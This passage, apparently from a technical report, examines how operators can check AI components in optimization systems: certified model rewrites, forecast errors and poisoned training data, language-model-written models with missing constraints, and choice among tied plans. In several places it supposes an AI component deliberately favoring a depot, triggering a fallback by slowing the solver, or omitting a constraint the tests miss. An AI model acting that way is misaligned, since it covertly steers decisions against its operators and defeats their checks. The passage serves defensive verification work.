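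Their own system uses an AI agent to prove that two formulations are equivalent for every possible instance, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. In their main test, it certified all 42 valid pairs and none of the 12 invalid ones, averaging about seven minutes and $1.18 per pair. The guarantee depends on translating both formulations faithfully into Lean.

### How RPX checks a rewritten model

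*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a checker for single instances. The checker takes the original model, the rewritten model and a certificate, and compares the two models with all their numbers filled in. It requires every feasible solution of either model to convert into a feasible solution of the other with no worse cost.

This makes the two optimal costs equal. The best plan in the original model converts into a plan in the new model that costs no more, so the new optimum cannot be higher. Converting in the other direction shows that it cannot be lower.

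Bai and colleagues illustrate the criterion with two links in a row. A shipper can send *q* = 0, 1 or 2 units through both links and earns 2 for each unit delivered. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each can carry 2 units. The original model has a yes-or-no variable for each link, *a* and *b*, and an AI agent replaces them with a single variable *z*:

- original: minimize *a* + 2*b* − 2*q*, subject to *q* ≤ 2*a* and *q* ≤ 2*b*
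- rewritten: minimize 3*z* − 2*q*, subject to *q* ≤ 2*z*

An original plan can be converted to a new one by keeping *q* and setting *z* to 0 if nothing moves and to 1 otherwise. If at least one unit moves, the constraint *q* ≤ 2*a* requires *a* to be at least ½. Since *a* is a whole number, it must be 1, and *b* must be 1 for the same reason. Opening both links therefore costs 3 in both plans. If nothing moves, the new plan costs nothing, so it is no worse than the original. A new plan can be converted back by keeping *q* and setting both *a* and *b* equal to *z*.

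The two models allow different plans. In the original, a shipper can open the first link, send nothing and pay 1. That plan converts into one that costs 0. The criterion allows the agent to drop such wasteful plans.

The certificate describes both conversions and justifies them in small steps of exact arithmetic, much like a VIPR file. RPX itself works out what the certificate has to prove by listing every bound, whole-number condition, constraint and cost comparison in the model that receives the converted plan, so a certificate cannot pass by leaving out a constraint. No valid certificate exists for the agent that dropped the link from depot A to store 1, because the 450 plan would have to convert into a restricted plan that costs at most 450, and no such plan exists.

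The guarantee depends on some software and not on the rest:

| An operator has to trust | An operator does not have to trust |
|---|---|
| the exact reading of both models | the AI agent that rewrote the model |
| the decoding of the certificate | the author of the certificate and the tools used to write it |
| exact arithmetic and the rules of inference | solvers and scripts used along the way |
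| the code that lists the required checks | explanations in ordinary language |

The trusted code that Bai and colleagues wrote is 3,893 lines long, while SCIP has more than a million lines. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) similarly separates building evidence from checking it, for optimization models generated by language models. One program builds the evidence, and another recomputes it exactly without relying on a solver's status or a language model's text.

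Bai and colleagues tested RPX on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of solver benchmarks. An AI agent had up to 30 minutes to rewrite each of the 240 instances, the largest of which has 1.4 million variables. RPX certified a rewritten model for every instance. The median check took 0.312 seconds, 95% of checks finished within 10.1 seconds, and the longest took 57.8 seconds. The largest certificate was about a gigabyte.

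One instance resembles a freight problem. Its original model tracks shipments to each destination separately. The agent replaced these separate shipments with a total for each link, which cut the number of variables from 2,550 to 850. Converting back requires splitting the totals so that every destination still gets what it needs. RPX has a built-in rule for this, based on a theorem about flows from a common source, and the whole check took 8 milliseconds.

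Bai and colleagues also gave RPX 12,544 invalid certificates, with faults such as wrong arithmetic and missing variables, and it rejected them all. It also rejected all 240 valid certificates that they attached to the wrong models. This is good evidence that the checker works, but unlike one of the VIPR checkers, it has not been formally proved correct.

### What the certificate leaves open

An RPX certificate does not show that the original model was right. If the original lacks a term for the units a center sends away, as the printed equation in Venkatachalam's paper does, a certified rewrite preserves the mistake. This matters more when AI also wrote the original model.

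The rewritten model also does not have to keep every equally good plan. In the two-depot example, an agent could require depot A to send none of its spare pallets to store 2, and depot B would then ship 50 pallets. It could instead require depot A to send 10, and depot B would ship 40 for the same total cost. RPX could certify either version, because every original plan costs at least 450 and can therefore be converted into the one the agent prefers. The criterion even permits a model with only one plan, provided that plan is optimal. An agent that favors depot B could thus choose among the tied plans and still produce a valid certificate.

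Bai and colleagues prepared the certificates after selecting the rewritten models, and their benchmark timings exclude that work. The median rewritten model has 18% fewer constraints, but they did not measure how much faster a solver handles the rewritten models. An operator would need a new certificate for each day's instance, whereas a Lean proof about the formulation covers every instance.

A certified rewrite combines well with a solver's own certificate. A VIPR file can prove a bound for the rewritten model, and the RPX certificate shows that the bound also holds for the original. The solver's plan converts back to a plan for the original model at no higher cost, so the proved gap cannot grow. This holds even if the solver stops early.

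### Delay and the fallback plan

Certificates do not protect an operator from a component that makes the solver miss its deadline. In *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, Cheng and Basu (2026) construct instances on which they prove that strong branching needs at most 2*n* + 1 cases, while a rule whose scores differ by an arbitrarily small amount needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For *n* = 30, that is at most 61 cases compared with more than two billion.

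Cheng and Basu note that these worst cases don't contradict the good results of learned rules on ordinary instances. But the cases show that accurate scores don't guarantee a fast search. A component could slow the solver on selected days and still look nearly perfect in a test that compares its scores with an expert rule's. Records of solving times would be more informative, particularly if the operator sometimes runs the same instance with the default rule.

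An operator can also limit the delay by giving half the computing power to a second copy of the solver that ignores the component. If halving the power doubles the solving time, the search takes at most about twice as long as it would with the default rule alone.

If the solver hasn't finished by the deadline, some systems fall back on its best plan so far, which may already be optimal even though the proof is incomplete. Others may switch to yesterday's plan, a simple rule or a learned policy. A component biased toward the fallback's decisions could trigger the fallback just by being slow, without producing a false plan or bound.

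The fallback's plan therefore needs the same checks as the solver's. Even an unfinished search usually provides a bound to check it against. In the truck example, the first relaxation gives a lower bound of 525 before the solver has split the problem. If the fallback rule always sends two large trucks, at a cost of 600, the operator can see that this plan costs at most 14.3% more than the best one and decide whether the trucks can wait a few more minutes.

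## AI that supplies the data or states the problem

An operator can check a rewritten model only by comparing it with an original. But in many systems a learned component supplies the numbers in the original, and a language model may also write its constraints. A certificate proves a claim about one written model with one set of numbers. If a number is wrong or a constraint is missing, the plan can be bad even if every step of the proof is correct.

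### A valid proof from a wrong cost

In predict-then-optimize, the trained model can forecast travel times or costs as well as demand. Suppose that in the two-depot example it predicts a cost of 3.9 instead of 5 for moving a pallet from depot B to store 1. Depot B then looks cheaper than depot A, which can supply store 1 at 4 per pallet. The solver sends 50 pallets from B to store 1 and 50 from A to store 2, for a predicted cost of 50×3.9 + 50×5 = 445. Prices of 3.9 at store 1 and 5 at store 2 never exceed the predicted cost of a link, so they prove that no plan costs less than 445 at the predicted costs. The certified gap is zero, but the company pays 500, 11.1% more than the 450 the best plan would have cost.

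An independent checker would accept this certificate because it reads the same wrong cost as the solver. Neither exact arithmetic nor a second solver would catch the error.

Researchers measure this kind of loss as regret. If *c* is the list of true costs, *ĉ* the predicted list, and *x*\*(·) the plan the solver chooses for a given list, then

regret = *c*·*x*\*(*ĉ*) − *c*·*x*\*(*c*).

Here the regret is 500 − 450 = 50. A small change in the error can make the regret jump. A reported cost of 4.1 is wrong by 0.9 but leaves the plan unchanged, so the regret is zero. With a reported cost of 3.9, the error is 1.1 and the regret is 50. Doubling all four costs would be a much larger error, but it would not change the plan.

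How large an error must be to do harm depends on the link's reduced cost, which is its cost minus the difference in price between its two ends. With the correct data, the link from B to store 1 has a reduced cost of 5 − 4 = 1, so the solver starts using it if the reported cost is too low by more than 1. A forecaster can therefore be accurate on average and still cause bad plans if its errors fall on links with small reduced costs.

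### How much corrupted data costs

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, measured the effect of errors in the training data. In their main routing test, a linear model learned to predict travel costs on a small grid from 400 past examples, and a solver used its predictions to find the shortest path. The researchers added random noise to the costs in 20% of the examples. They ran similar tests on random linear programs and with a small neural network as the forecaster, corrupting 30% of the examples in each. The last column shows the results of a repair method that gives less weight to suspicious examples:

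| Test | Regret, clean data | Regret, corrupted data | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Random linear programs | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Shortest path, neural network | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.45 |

The figures are averages over 100 runs and comparable only within a row. Corruption raised regret by about 18% in the first test and 28% in the second. Most of the regret was present even with clean data, because the forecasts were imperfect.

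Random noise is a mild test because it isn't chosen to do damage. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) made small changes to forecasters' inputs in whichever direction did the most harm. The study compared an ordinary forecaster with ten decision-focused ones, which are trained to reduce regret rather than forecasting error. Some attacks targeted the accuracy of the forecast, and others targeted the quality of the decision.

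When the task was to choose which items to pack into a limited space, the methods with the lowest regret before the attack were the most robust to attacks on the forecast and the least robust to attacks on the decision. All the methods were fairly robust on a shortest-path problem and an investment problem. The damage therefore depends a good deal on the problem, and a test of forecast accuracy can miss an attack on the decision.

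In power dispatch, a neighboring case, the network produces the plan itself. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, changed the demand figures in the training data by up to 75%, in the direction that most increased the network's error. One of their three methods uses a fixed calculation in ordinary code to turn every network output into a feasible plan. Its plans stayed feasible after the attack but became more expensive, with their average gap from the optimum rising from 3.8% to 11.0%. The two methods without this guarantee produced plans that broke the constraints, with average gaps above 200%.

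### Learned values at Lyft

The ride-hailing company Lyft puts learned numbers into a solver's objective. Every few seconds, its system collects the waiting riders and available drivers and decides whom to match. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the model. Each possible match has a weight, and a solver maximizes the total weight while assigning at most one rider to each driver and one driver to each rider. Exact methods solve this problem quickly.

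The weights come from a learned estimate *V* of how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. The weight of a trip is

*r* + (1 − *p*) × (*γ*ᵈ·*V*(destination) − *V*(current position)),

where *r* is the expected fare, *p* the chance of a cancellation, *d* the length of the trip and *γ* a factor that discounts later earnings.

In a simplified example without cancellations or discounting, a driver in Oakland has a learned value of $225. One rider will pay $45 to go to San Francisco, where the driver's value would be $210, so the weight is 45 + 210 − 225 = 30. Another will pay $25 to go to the airport, where the value would be $235, so the weight is 25 + 235 − 225 = 35. The solver chooses the airport trip. If the learned value at the airport were $225, that trip's weight would be only 25 and the solver would choose San Francisco. In both cases, the solver's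 choice is provably optimal for the weights it was given.

Lyft updates the values continuously as trips finish, so a check of the weights may be out of date by the next day. Azagirre and colleagues decided that deep networks were not transparent enough for such a critical component. They estimate each value as a weighted sum of simpler factors, such as the zone, the time of day and the type of vehicle. Staff can map the values and see, for example, that at night only downtown San Francisco offers drivers high earnings.

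Lyft tested the new weights by switching them on and off across whole regions for about a month. It could not assign half the drivers to each version, because both groups would have competed for the same riders. While the learned weights were on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

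This is good evidence that the learned weights work well on average, but not that any particular weight is right. An early version didn't account for some details of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in what Azagirre and colleagues call a "nontrivial number of cases". A proof that each match had the highest total weight would not have revealed the problem.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

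The most direct defense is to compare each prediction with what happens later. In the example with the 3.9, the first invoice would show that depot B charges 5 per pallet for deliveries to store 1, and the operator could correct the figure.

This defense is much weaker when the error makes a good option look bad. Suppose the trained model outputs the correct costs except for the link from depot A to store 1, which it puts at 5.1 instead of 4. The solver avoids that link and finds a plan that costs 500. The invoices also come to 500, so every prediction the operator can check is correct. The company still pays 50 too much, and the invoices don't reveal this because they don't cover the link it did not use.

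Occasional test shipments can uncover such errors. At the reported costs, sending one pallet to store 1 from depot A instead of depot B would cost 0.1 more. The invoice would show the true cost of 4. A company with thousands of unused links can test only some of them, so it makes sense to start with those that would enter the plan after a small change in cost.

Even when forecasts are unbiased, invoices tend to be higher than planned. Suppose ten carriers all charge 5, and the forecasts for them range from 4.5 to 5.5. The solver chooses the carrier forecast at 4.5, and the bill comes to 0.5 more than planned. Decision researchers call this the optimizer's curse. An operator should expect some overrun and look for overruns that are larger than usual or forecast errors that keep favoring the same carrier. A small deliberate bias could be hard to distinguish from the normal effect.

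### Using a second source of data

An operator can also price the plan with data from another source. If the carriers' published rates put the cost from B to store 1 at 5, the plan that supposedly cost 445 costs 500 at those rates. Solving the problem again with those rates gives a bound of 450 and reveals the gap of 11.1%.

Solvers can help find the numbers worth checking, since they can calculate how far each cost could move before the plan changes. In this case, the plan depends on the claim that depot B is cheaper than depot A for store 1, at 3.9 compared with 4, so an operator with time to look up only two rates should look up those.

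Checking data against a second source helps only if the two sources' errors are independent. Two forecasters trained on the same faulty sales records may agree and both be wrong. When they disagree, the operator knows that at least one is wrong but not which to believe. A freight rate is also easier to check than next week's demand, because the operator can look up the rate but can only compare a demand forecast with another forecast.

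Zhang and colleagues' repair method uses a small set of trusted records as its second source. It estimates how each training example changes the reduced costs for those records. It then gives less weight to examples that push the solver toward the wrong plans and retrains the forecaster. In the shortest-path test, this removed 39% of the extra regret caused by the corruption. With the neural network, the same version of the method made the results slightly worse, although a simpler version helped.

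The amount of trusted data matters too. In a separate test, ordinary training did better with very few trusted records, training on the trusted records alone did better with many, and the repair method did best in between.

### Planning for a range of costs

Robust optimization looks for a plan that remains acceptable when the data are wrong by up to a stated amount. Suppose the operator assumes that the reported costs may be too low by a total of up to 1.1 per pallet across the four links. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the link with the largest shipment, so for any plan:

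true cost ≤ reported cost + 1.1 × largest shipment.

The solver now minimizes the right-hand side. With the false report of 3.9, the plan that looked cheapest has a worst case of 445 + 1.1×50 = 500. Sending 25 pallets over each of the four links has a reported cost of 447.5 and a worst case of 447.5 + 1.1×25 = 475. The solver chooses the second plan, whose true cost is also 475.

The protection costs the company money if the trained model reports all the costs correctly, because the robust solver still spreads the shipments evenly and the company pays 475 instead of 450.

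In *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) built a similar penalty on large shipments into the training of the forecaster. They tested it on a network with 10 locations and 30 links, training on clean data and then corrupting the inputs available at the time of the decision to anywhere from zero to six times their true values. Their method consistently led to lower regret than the standard one. They kept the corruption within the range they had set the method up for, so the result does not show what happens when the errors are larger.

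Larger errors can defeat the defense. If the trained model in the two-depot example reports 2.8 instead of 3.9, the robust solver again sends 50 pallets from B to store 1. It calculates a maximum cost of 390 + 1.1×50 = 445, but the company pays 500. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) points out that classical robust methods rely on predictions with known error margins, which may not be available when data is corrupted by malice or mistake. An operator can estimate ordinary forecasting errors from past records, but those records don't show how wrong a corrupted source's next report could be.

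### When a language model writes the model

Language models can now turn a request in ordinary words into variables, constraints and an objective. The chip company NVIDIA offers a workflow that does this for its solver, cuOpt. A planner might ask for a 12-week production and stock plan that meets forecast demand at the lowest cost. One AI agent divides the task among others. Typically, one extracts and validates the data, another writes the mathematical model, and a third calls the solver. The first agent then summarizes the plan, which a person can review or send straight to the systems that carry it out.

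Suppose an agent writes the two-depot model but leaves out depot A's stock limit:

- minimize 4·A1 + 5·A2 + 5·B1 + 5·B2
- stock: B1 + B2 ≤ 60
- needs: A1 + B1 ≥ 50 and A2 + B2 ≥ 50
- no variable is negative

The solver may now send 50 pallets from depot A to each store, 100 in total, although the depot holds only 60. This plan costs 450, the same as the best real plan. The original certificate, with prices of 4 and 5 at the stores and 0 at the depots, still proves that no plan costs less. The plan also passes a feasibility check against the written model, because the model omits depot A's supply limit.

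Developers usually evaluate such agents by comparing the optimal cost with a known answer. The faulty model would pass that test, since both answers are 450. An operator with a new problem has no known answer to compare against, and no original model for a checker like RPX to use.

### Changing a number to find a missing constraint

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test a model by changing its numbers and solving it again. Each number in a problem description has a role, such as a stock limit, a requirement or a unit cost. The role determines how any correct model must react when the number changes. In the two-depot example, four of their tests would work like this:

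| Change | A correct model | The model without A's stock limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise depot A's stock to 70 | cost must not rise | 450, passes |
| Set both stores' needs to zero | cost must be 0 | 0, passes |
| Make the link from A to store 1 extremely expensive | same cost as without the link, 500 | 500, passes |
| Set depot A's stock to zero | must have no feasible plan | 450, fails |

With depot A empty, the company has 60 pallets and needs 100. A model that still returns 450 must be missing the stock limit. The failed test proves the model is faulty and identifies the number involved. The first test doesn't detect the error because a correct model's cost may also stay the same when a depot with spare stock gets more.

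Another test swaps the numbers of two interchangeable items, such as two stores. Suppose a model contains all the constraints but multiplies the cost from depot A to store 1 by ten, so that 4 becomes 40. Its plan avoids that link and costs 500, while a correct model's plan costs 450. If the two stores' numbers are swapped, depot A's cost is 5 to store 1 and 4 to store 2. A correct model still gives 450, since only the names have changed. The faulty model's answer falls to 450, because it turns the 5 into 50 but uses the 4 correctly. Tests that change one number at a time generally miss this kind of error, because the faulty model's answer still moves in the right direction.

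Li and Hai prove that a correct model passes every test, provided that the roles are right and the arithmetic is exact. This is an advantage over methods that use thresholds. One earlier method shrinks a capacity, such as a depot's, almost to zero and flags a possible missing constraint if the cost moves by less than 5%. But the cost also stays the same if the model is correct and the plan doesn't need that depot.

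### What the tests found

Li and Hai started with 326 correct models from a standard collection of word problems. Their tests flagged none of these models, while their version of the threshold method flagged 54.9%. They then made 6,947 faulty versions by planting one error in each. The tests caught 56.1% of the core errors, which include omitted constraints, reversed constraints and missing costs.

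Almost a quarter of the versions with detectable kinds of error still gave the correct optimal value, as the model without A's stock limit does. Comparing answers would miss all of these, but the new tests caught 40.4% of them. Testing one model took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds.

The results depend heavily on whether the tester has an independent description of the constraints the problem should contain:

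| Planted error | Caught with a description | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize and maximize swapped | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Cost or profit term left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the description, the detection rate across all planted errors fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and the rate for omitted constraints fell to zero. The tester can only know that an empty depot A should make the problem infeasible if it has a source that mentions A's stock limit. If its only source is a generated model that omits the limit, the test will omit it too.

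Li and Hai's modeling system has a simpler safeguard against some omissions. A language model first lists every number in the problem description with its role, and the system rejects a generated model that leaves out a number it should use. This would catch the missing 60 if the list contains it. The safeguard does not cover constraints that use no number from the description. In an example about choosing which depots to open, Li and Hai corrupted the rule that a closed depot ships nothing, and the tests did not detect the change.

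No test of this kind can detect the last two errors in the table. Doubling the whole objective is harmless because the same plan remains the best, but an extra constraint can matter more. A rule that depot A ships at most 10,000 pallets changes nothing in the two-depot example, even when a test doubles the stock, but it could make plans more expensive once the depot has grown. The tests can only detect constraints that affect the results in the cases tested.

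The zero false-alarm rate also depends on assigning each number the correct role. When a language model assigned the roles, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated models that had the right optimal value. Li and Hai examined all 155 and found that about 23% were faulty. The rest were false alarms caused by the language model assigning a number the wrong role, for example by treating a cost per unit as a requirement. Skipping tests where the stated role conflicted with the number's use in the model cut the 155 flags to 13, but the remaining tests also caught fewer wrong models.

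### Asking another language model

Other systems use language models to find the errors. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one agent to translate the finished model back into a description of its parts, and another to compare this description with the original problem. A second pair of agents puts the solution into words and looks for absurdities. A plan in which depot A ships 100 pallets is easy to recognize as wrong if the depot has only 60 in stock. But the faulty model has several optimal plans, and the solver might return one that ships only 50 pallets from each depot. That solution would look fine, and only comparing the model with the problem could reveal the missing stock limit.

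Liu and colleagues observe that language models often leave out constraints that a problem description takes for granted. In their example, a model of water flowing through a network lacked the rule that inflow must equal outflow at each intermediate point. The equation in Venkatachalam's paper that omits outgoing stock is a similar error. Opt-Verifier first identifies the type of problem, which indicates the constraints that such problems normally have.

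Opt-Verifier averaged 64.3% accuracy across five collections of test problems, compared with 32.7% for simple prompting. Its accuracy ranged from 96.5% on elementary problems to 34.3% on the hardest collection. Its agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

*TriVAL*, by Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds checks at earlier stages. Language models check and revise the interpretation of the problem, then the mathematical model, and finally the program code, each before the next stage begins. The interpretation includes a list of ambiguities and how the system resolved them. An operator could use it to see whether "depot A holds 60 pallets" was treated as a limit or as background information. Fang and colleagues report the largest improvements on the hardest problems.

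A specific case may be easier for a language model to check than a page of equations. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to produce such cases. For each constraint, the solver finds one plan that satisfies it with room to spare, one that only just satisfies it and one that breaks it. The language model then judges from the problem description whether each plan is allowed.

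In one example, a faulty timber model limits stock to 20 units instead of 200,000. The solver produces plans with 19, 20 and 21 units, and the faulty model allows only the first two. A language model can easily determine from the problem description that all three should be allowed, which exposes the error. To check the objective, the system gives the language model every value except the total profit and asks it to calculate that.

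This method produces no test cases for a missing constraint. Someone could still notice by chance that depot A's stock limit is missing, if a plan that the solver built to test another constraint shipped 100 pallets from that depot.

Li and Hai compared their tests with language-model judges on 132 faulty models and 60 correct ones:

| Method | Faulty models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
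| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| Threshold method | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The zero in the first row is expected, because the correct models had all passed Li and Hai's tests beforehand. The faulty models also included 24 with the two undetectable errors. Of the other 108, the DeepSeek judge caught 105 on its own, and adding the tests raised the total to only 106. The tests' advantage is that each flag comes with a proof, whereas the judge's confidence was just as high when it was wrong. Many of the judge's false positives were models flagged for allowing fractions where the reference model also allowed them.

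### Mistakes and deliberate omissions

These figures cover only errors that Li and Hai planted mechanically or that language models happened to make. A component that leaves out a constraint on purpose could choose one that the tests miss, and the tests missed 57% of the planted omissions even with an independent description. If the same component also lists the problem's numbers, it can leave depot A's 60 pallets out of both the list and the model.

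An operator can make this harder by taking the stock limits from the warehouse's records and checking every finished plan against them. A plan that ships 100 pallets from depot A would fail the check, whatever the reason for the omission. The check covers only rules that someone has written down and, as with rewritten models, it can't catch a model that is too strict. Catching one requires a bound from a model that the component did not write.

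## The choice among plans that all pass

Even with accurate data and a correct model, a checker often accepts more than one plan. The slack is the set of plans that would pass the operator's checks. Whoever picks from this set has some power, because the choice can decide which depot, carrier or supplier gets the work.

In the two-depot example, depot A's ten spare pallets can go to store 2 at no extra cost, so depot B can ship any number of pallets from 40 to 50. The operator pays the same across that range, but if a separate company runs depot B and charges by the pallet, it gets 25% more revenue from shipping 50 pallets than from shipping 40.

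Accepting an optimality gap adds to the slack. Each pallet that store 1 receives from depot B instead of depot A raises the cost by 1, so a 1% gap lets four pallets switch:

| Largest gap allowed | Highest cost allowed | Pallets depot B can ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 450 | 40 to 50 |
| 0.5% | 452.25 | 40 to 52 |
| 1% | 454.5 | 40 to 54 |
| 2% | 459 | 40 to 59 |

An operator can compute these ranges with a solver. After finding the lowest cost, the operator adds the constraint "cost ≤ 454.5" and asks for the largest and smallest possible loads at depot B. *DiversiTree* (2022) uses the same kind of cost limit to list near-optimal plans one by one, but a complete list soon becomes impractical. A company with 20 separate pairs of depots like this one would have 11²⁰ equally cheap plans, even counting only whole pallets.

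Solvers have to return one of the tied plans, and their choice can be arbitrary. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school with three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can admit the twins and one of the other applicants, or the three applicants who aren't twins. On their default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always leave out the twins, regardless of the order in which the variables are entered. A check of the solution would find nothing wrong, although nobody decided to exclude the twins.

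### Who earns what in an electricity market

Electricity markets provide the best measurements of how such choices affect the businesses involved. In many markets, a grid operator collects offers from power stations and uses a solver to decide which stations will run in each hour of the next day. The stations belong to different companies, so choosing between two schedules with nearly the same cost can determine which companies make money.

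Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, studied this with offers from 276 generating units in New England. They computed the cheapest schedule for a day, at $8.07 million, and compared it with eleven schedules from an older method, which cost 0.53% to 1.82% more. Each of the eleven changed the earnings of 109 to 141 units, where earnings are payments minus the costs stated in the unit's offer.

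Even much smaller gaps had visible effects. Before reaching the cheapest schedule, the solver CPLEX found five others that cost at most 0.005% more. Two units had identical offers, and both ran in the cheapest schedule, but only one ran in each of the five others. Prices also changed, because the market pays all stations the same hourly price, which depends on the schedule. In one hour, the first of the five schedules produced a price of $114.95 per megawatt-hour instead of $59.72.

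Most markets of this kind also make top-up payments to stations whose revenue doesn't cover the costs in their offers. Across the eleven schedules, these payments reduced the average change in a unit's earnings from between $6 and $74 per megawatt-hour to less than $0.40. But the largest change in any one unit's daily earnings stayed the same, at more than $23,000 in every schedule, because top-ups don't reduce unexpected gains.

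Sioshansi and colleagues then solved a fuller model of the market, with top-up payments included. CPLEX found 38 schedules before it reached the best one. These are five of them, in the order in which CPLEX found them:

| Schedule | Gap | Average change in earnings per MWh | Largest change per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 18th | 0.09% | $0.19 | $0.84 |
| 20th | 0.06% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
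| 34th | 0.001% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38th | under 0.000001% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

Schedules closer to the lowest cost did not reliably shift earnings less. The 34th schedule was over a hundred times closer to the lowest cost than the 17th, yet it changed earnings by six times as much on average. These average changes are small compared with the roughly $30 per megawatt-hour that units earned overall in the simpler model, so most companies would hardly notice them. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012) found in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* that stations that run only when demand peaks are the most exposed.

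The differences between these schedules arose by accident from the way the algorithms search, and nobody steered them toward a particular company. Someone choosing on purpose could presumably produce larger differences.

### Payment rules that limit the stakes

Sioshansi and colleagues expected the problem to persist unless grid operators could find the exact optimum. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2020) showed in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* that the problem depends heavily on how the market sets prices.

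They give an example with 15 generators. Five cheap ones can supply a total of 125 megawatts at $10 per megawatt-hour. Five others cost $15, but each must run at exactly 25 megawatts or not at all. The last five cost $25. Demand is just above 225 megawatts, so the best schedule uses all the cheap generators, four of the $15 ones and a little power from a $25 one. Five schedules do this, each leaving a different $15 generator off.

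Under the usual rule, the last increment of power sets the price at $25. Each $15 generator that runs makes a profit of 25 × (25 − 15) = $250, and the one that stays off makes nothing. The alternative rule calculates prices as if generators could run at any fraction of their output. The price is then $15, and a $15 generator makes no profit whether it runs or not. There are still five schedules to choose from, but the choice doesn't affect any company's profit.

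Eldridge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They add up the changes in every generator's profit and in what consumers pay, ignoring whether each change is a gain or a loss, and call the total the redistribution. If prices come from a relaxation of the model, and so don't depend on which schedule the solver found, then

redistribution ≤ 2 × (cost − lower bound) + 4 × (cost − relaxation's cost).

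The argument uses duality, like the price proofs for the two depots. At fixed prices, each generator has a maximum profit that is the same for every schedule. Actual profits fall short of these maximums by a total of at most the gap between the schedule's cost and a bound computed from the prices. When that gap is small, no generator's profit can depend much on the schedule. For example, if a schedule costs 0.05% more than the lower bound and 0.28% more than the relaxation, the redistribution is at most 1.22% of the cost.

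In tests, the redistribution was usually far below this limit. Eldridge and colleagues tested schedules within 0.1% of the best on a standard system with 96 generators and on PJM, a large US market with about 1,000. On the standard system, the average redistribution was 10.1% of the total cost under the usual rule and 0.12% under the new one. On PJM, it was 0.80% under the usual rule and 0.01% under the new one. But a version of the rule that relaxed only the generators already running raised the figure on the standard system to 25.1%.

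### From power stations to carriers and depots

Logistics plans have slack for the same reasons electricity schedules do. Decisions come in whole units, many options cost nearly the same, and the solver often stops before the optimality gap reaches zero. When separate companies own the trucks and depots, a choice between near-equal plans shifts business from one company to another. An operator who watches only the total cost will not see this shift. Eldridge and colleagues note that a reshuffle of electricity schedules can be hard to detect because the total cost may not change.

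The size of the effects does not carry over to freight. In the electricity studies, a new schedule could change the price for everyone, including stations whose output stayed the same. A shipper that has agreed rates with its carriers in advance changes only how much work each carrier gets by switching plans. There is also no freight equivalent of the 276 New England units, so nobody knows how many carriers gain or lose when a routing plan is 1% above the best.

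A simple payment scheme can apply the idea behind the pricing rule. Suppose depot B makes a profit of 1 on each pallet, or between 40 and 50 a day. The shipper could instead pay B only its handling cost per pallet, plus a fixed fee of 45 a day. B would then make a profit of 45 a day regardless of its load, so it would have no financial reason to influence the plan. The slack would remain, however, and a component could still favor B for some other reason.

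### Signatures in chip layouts

Chip design provides independent evidence of slack. Laying out a chip is a hard optimization problem with a great many good solutions, and companies choose among them according to a secret signature. The choices then serve as a watermark, a hidden mark that companies use to prove ownership.

*Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection* (Kahng, Lach and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the idea with a logic problem that has 556 valid solutions. Adding a signature as extra conditions leaves only two of them, so a valid solution picked at random has a 0.36% chance of being one of the two. The mark does not make the solution worse in this case; it "simply guides which solution is selected". The paper also reports essentially no loss of quality from marking the placement of components on industrial chips.

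Kahng and Liu (2026) obtained much stronger marks in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*. On eight test designs, choices that depended on a secret key changed wiring length and power consumption by less than 1%. The probability that an unmarked layout would match the key as closely by coincidence was below 10⁻³² for every design. When they tried 5,000 wrong keys on each design, the layouts matched about as often as chance would predict.

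The electricity studies show that nearly equal plans differ by accident. The watermarking studies show that someone can also choose among good solutions for a reason unrelated to quality, with almost no loss of quality and without leaving a pattern that outsiders can recognize. The room for such choices is limited, though. In the watermarking study *ICMarks* (2024), which treats a 0.5% loss of quality as acceptable, marking three regions of a layout lengthened the wiring by over 20%.

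Chip designs also offer far more choices than most delivery plans. The smallest of Kahng and Liu's test designs has about 60,000 components, and a watermark can use details that affect nobody. A planning component that steers more freight through depot B has less freedom, because it has to increase B's total, which the operator can count.

### Leaving less to choose

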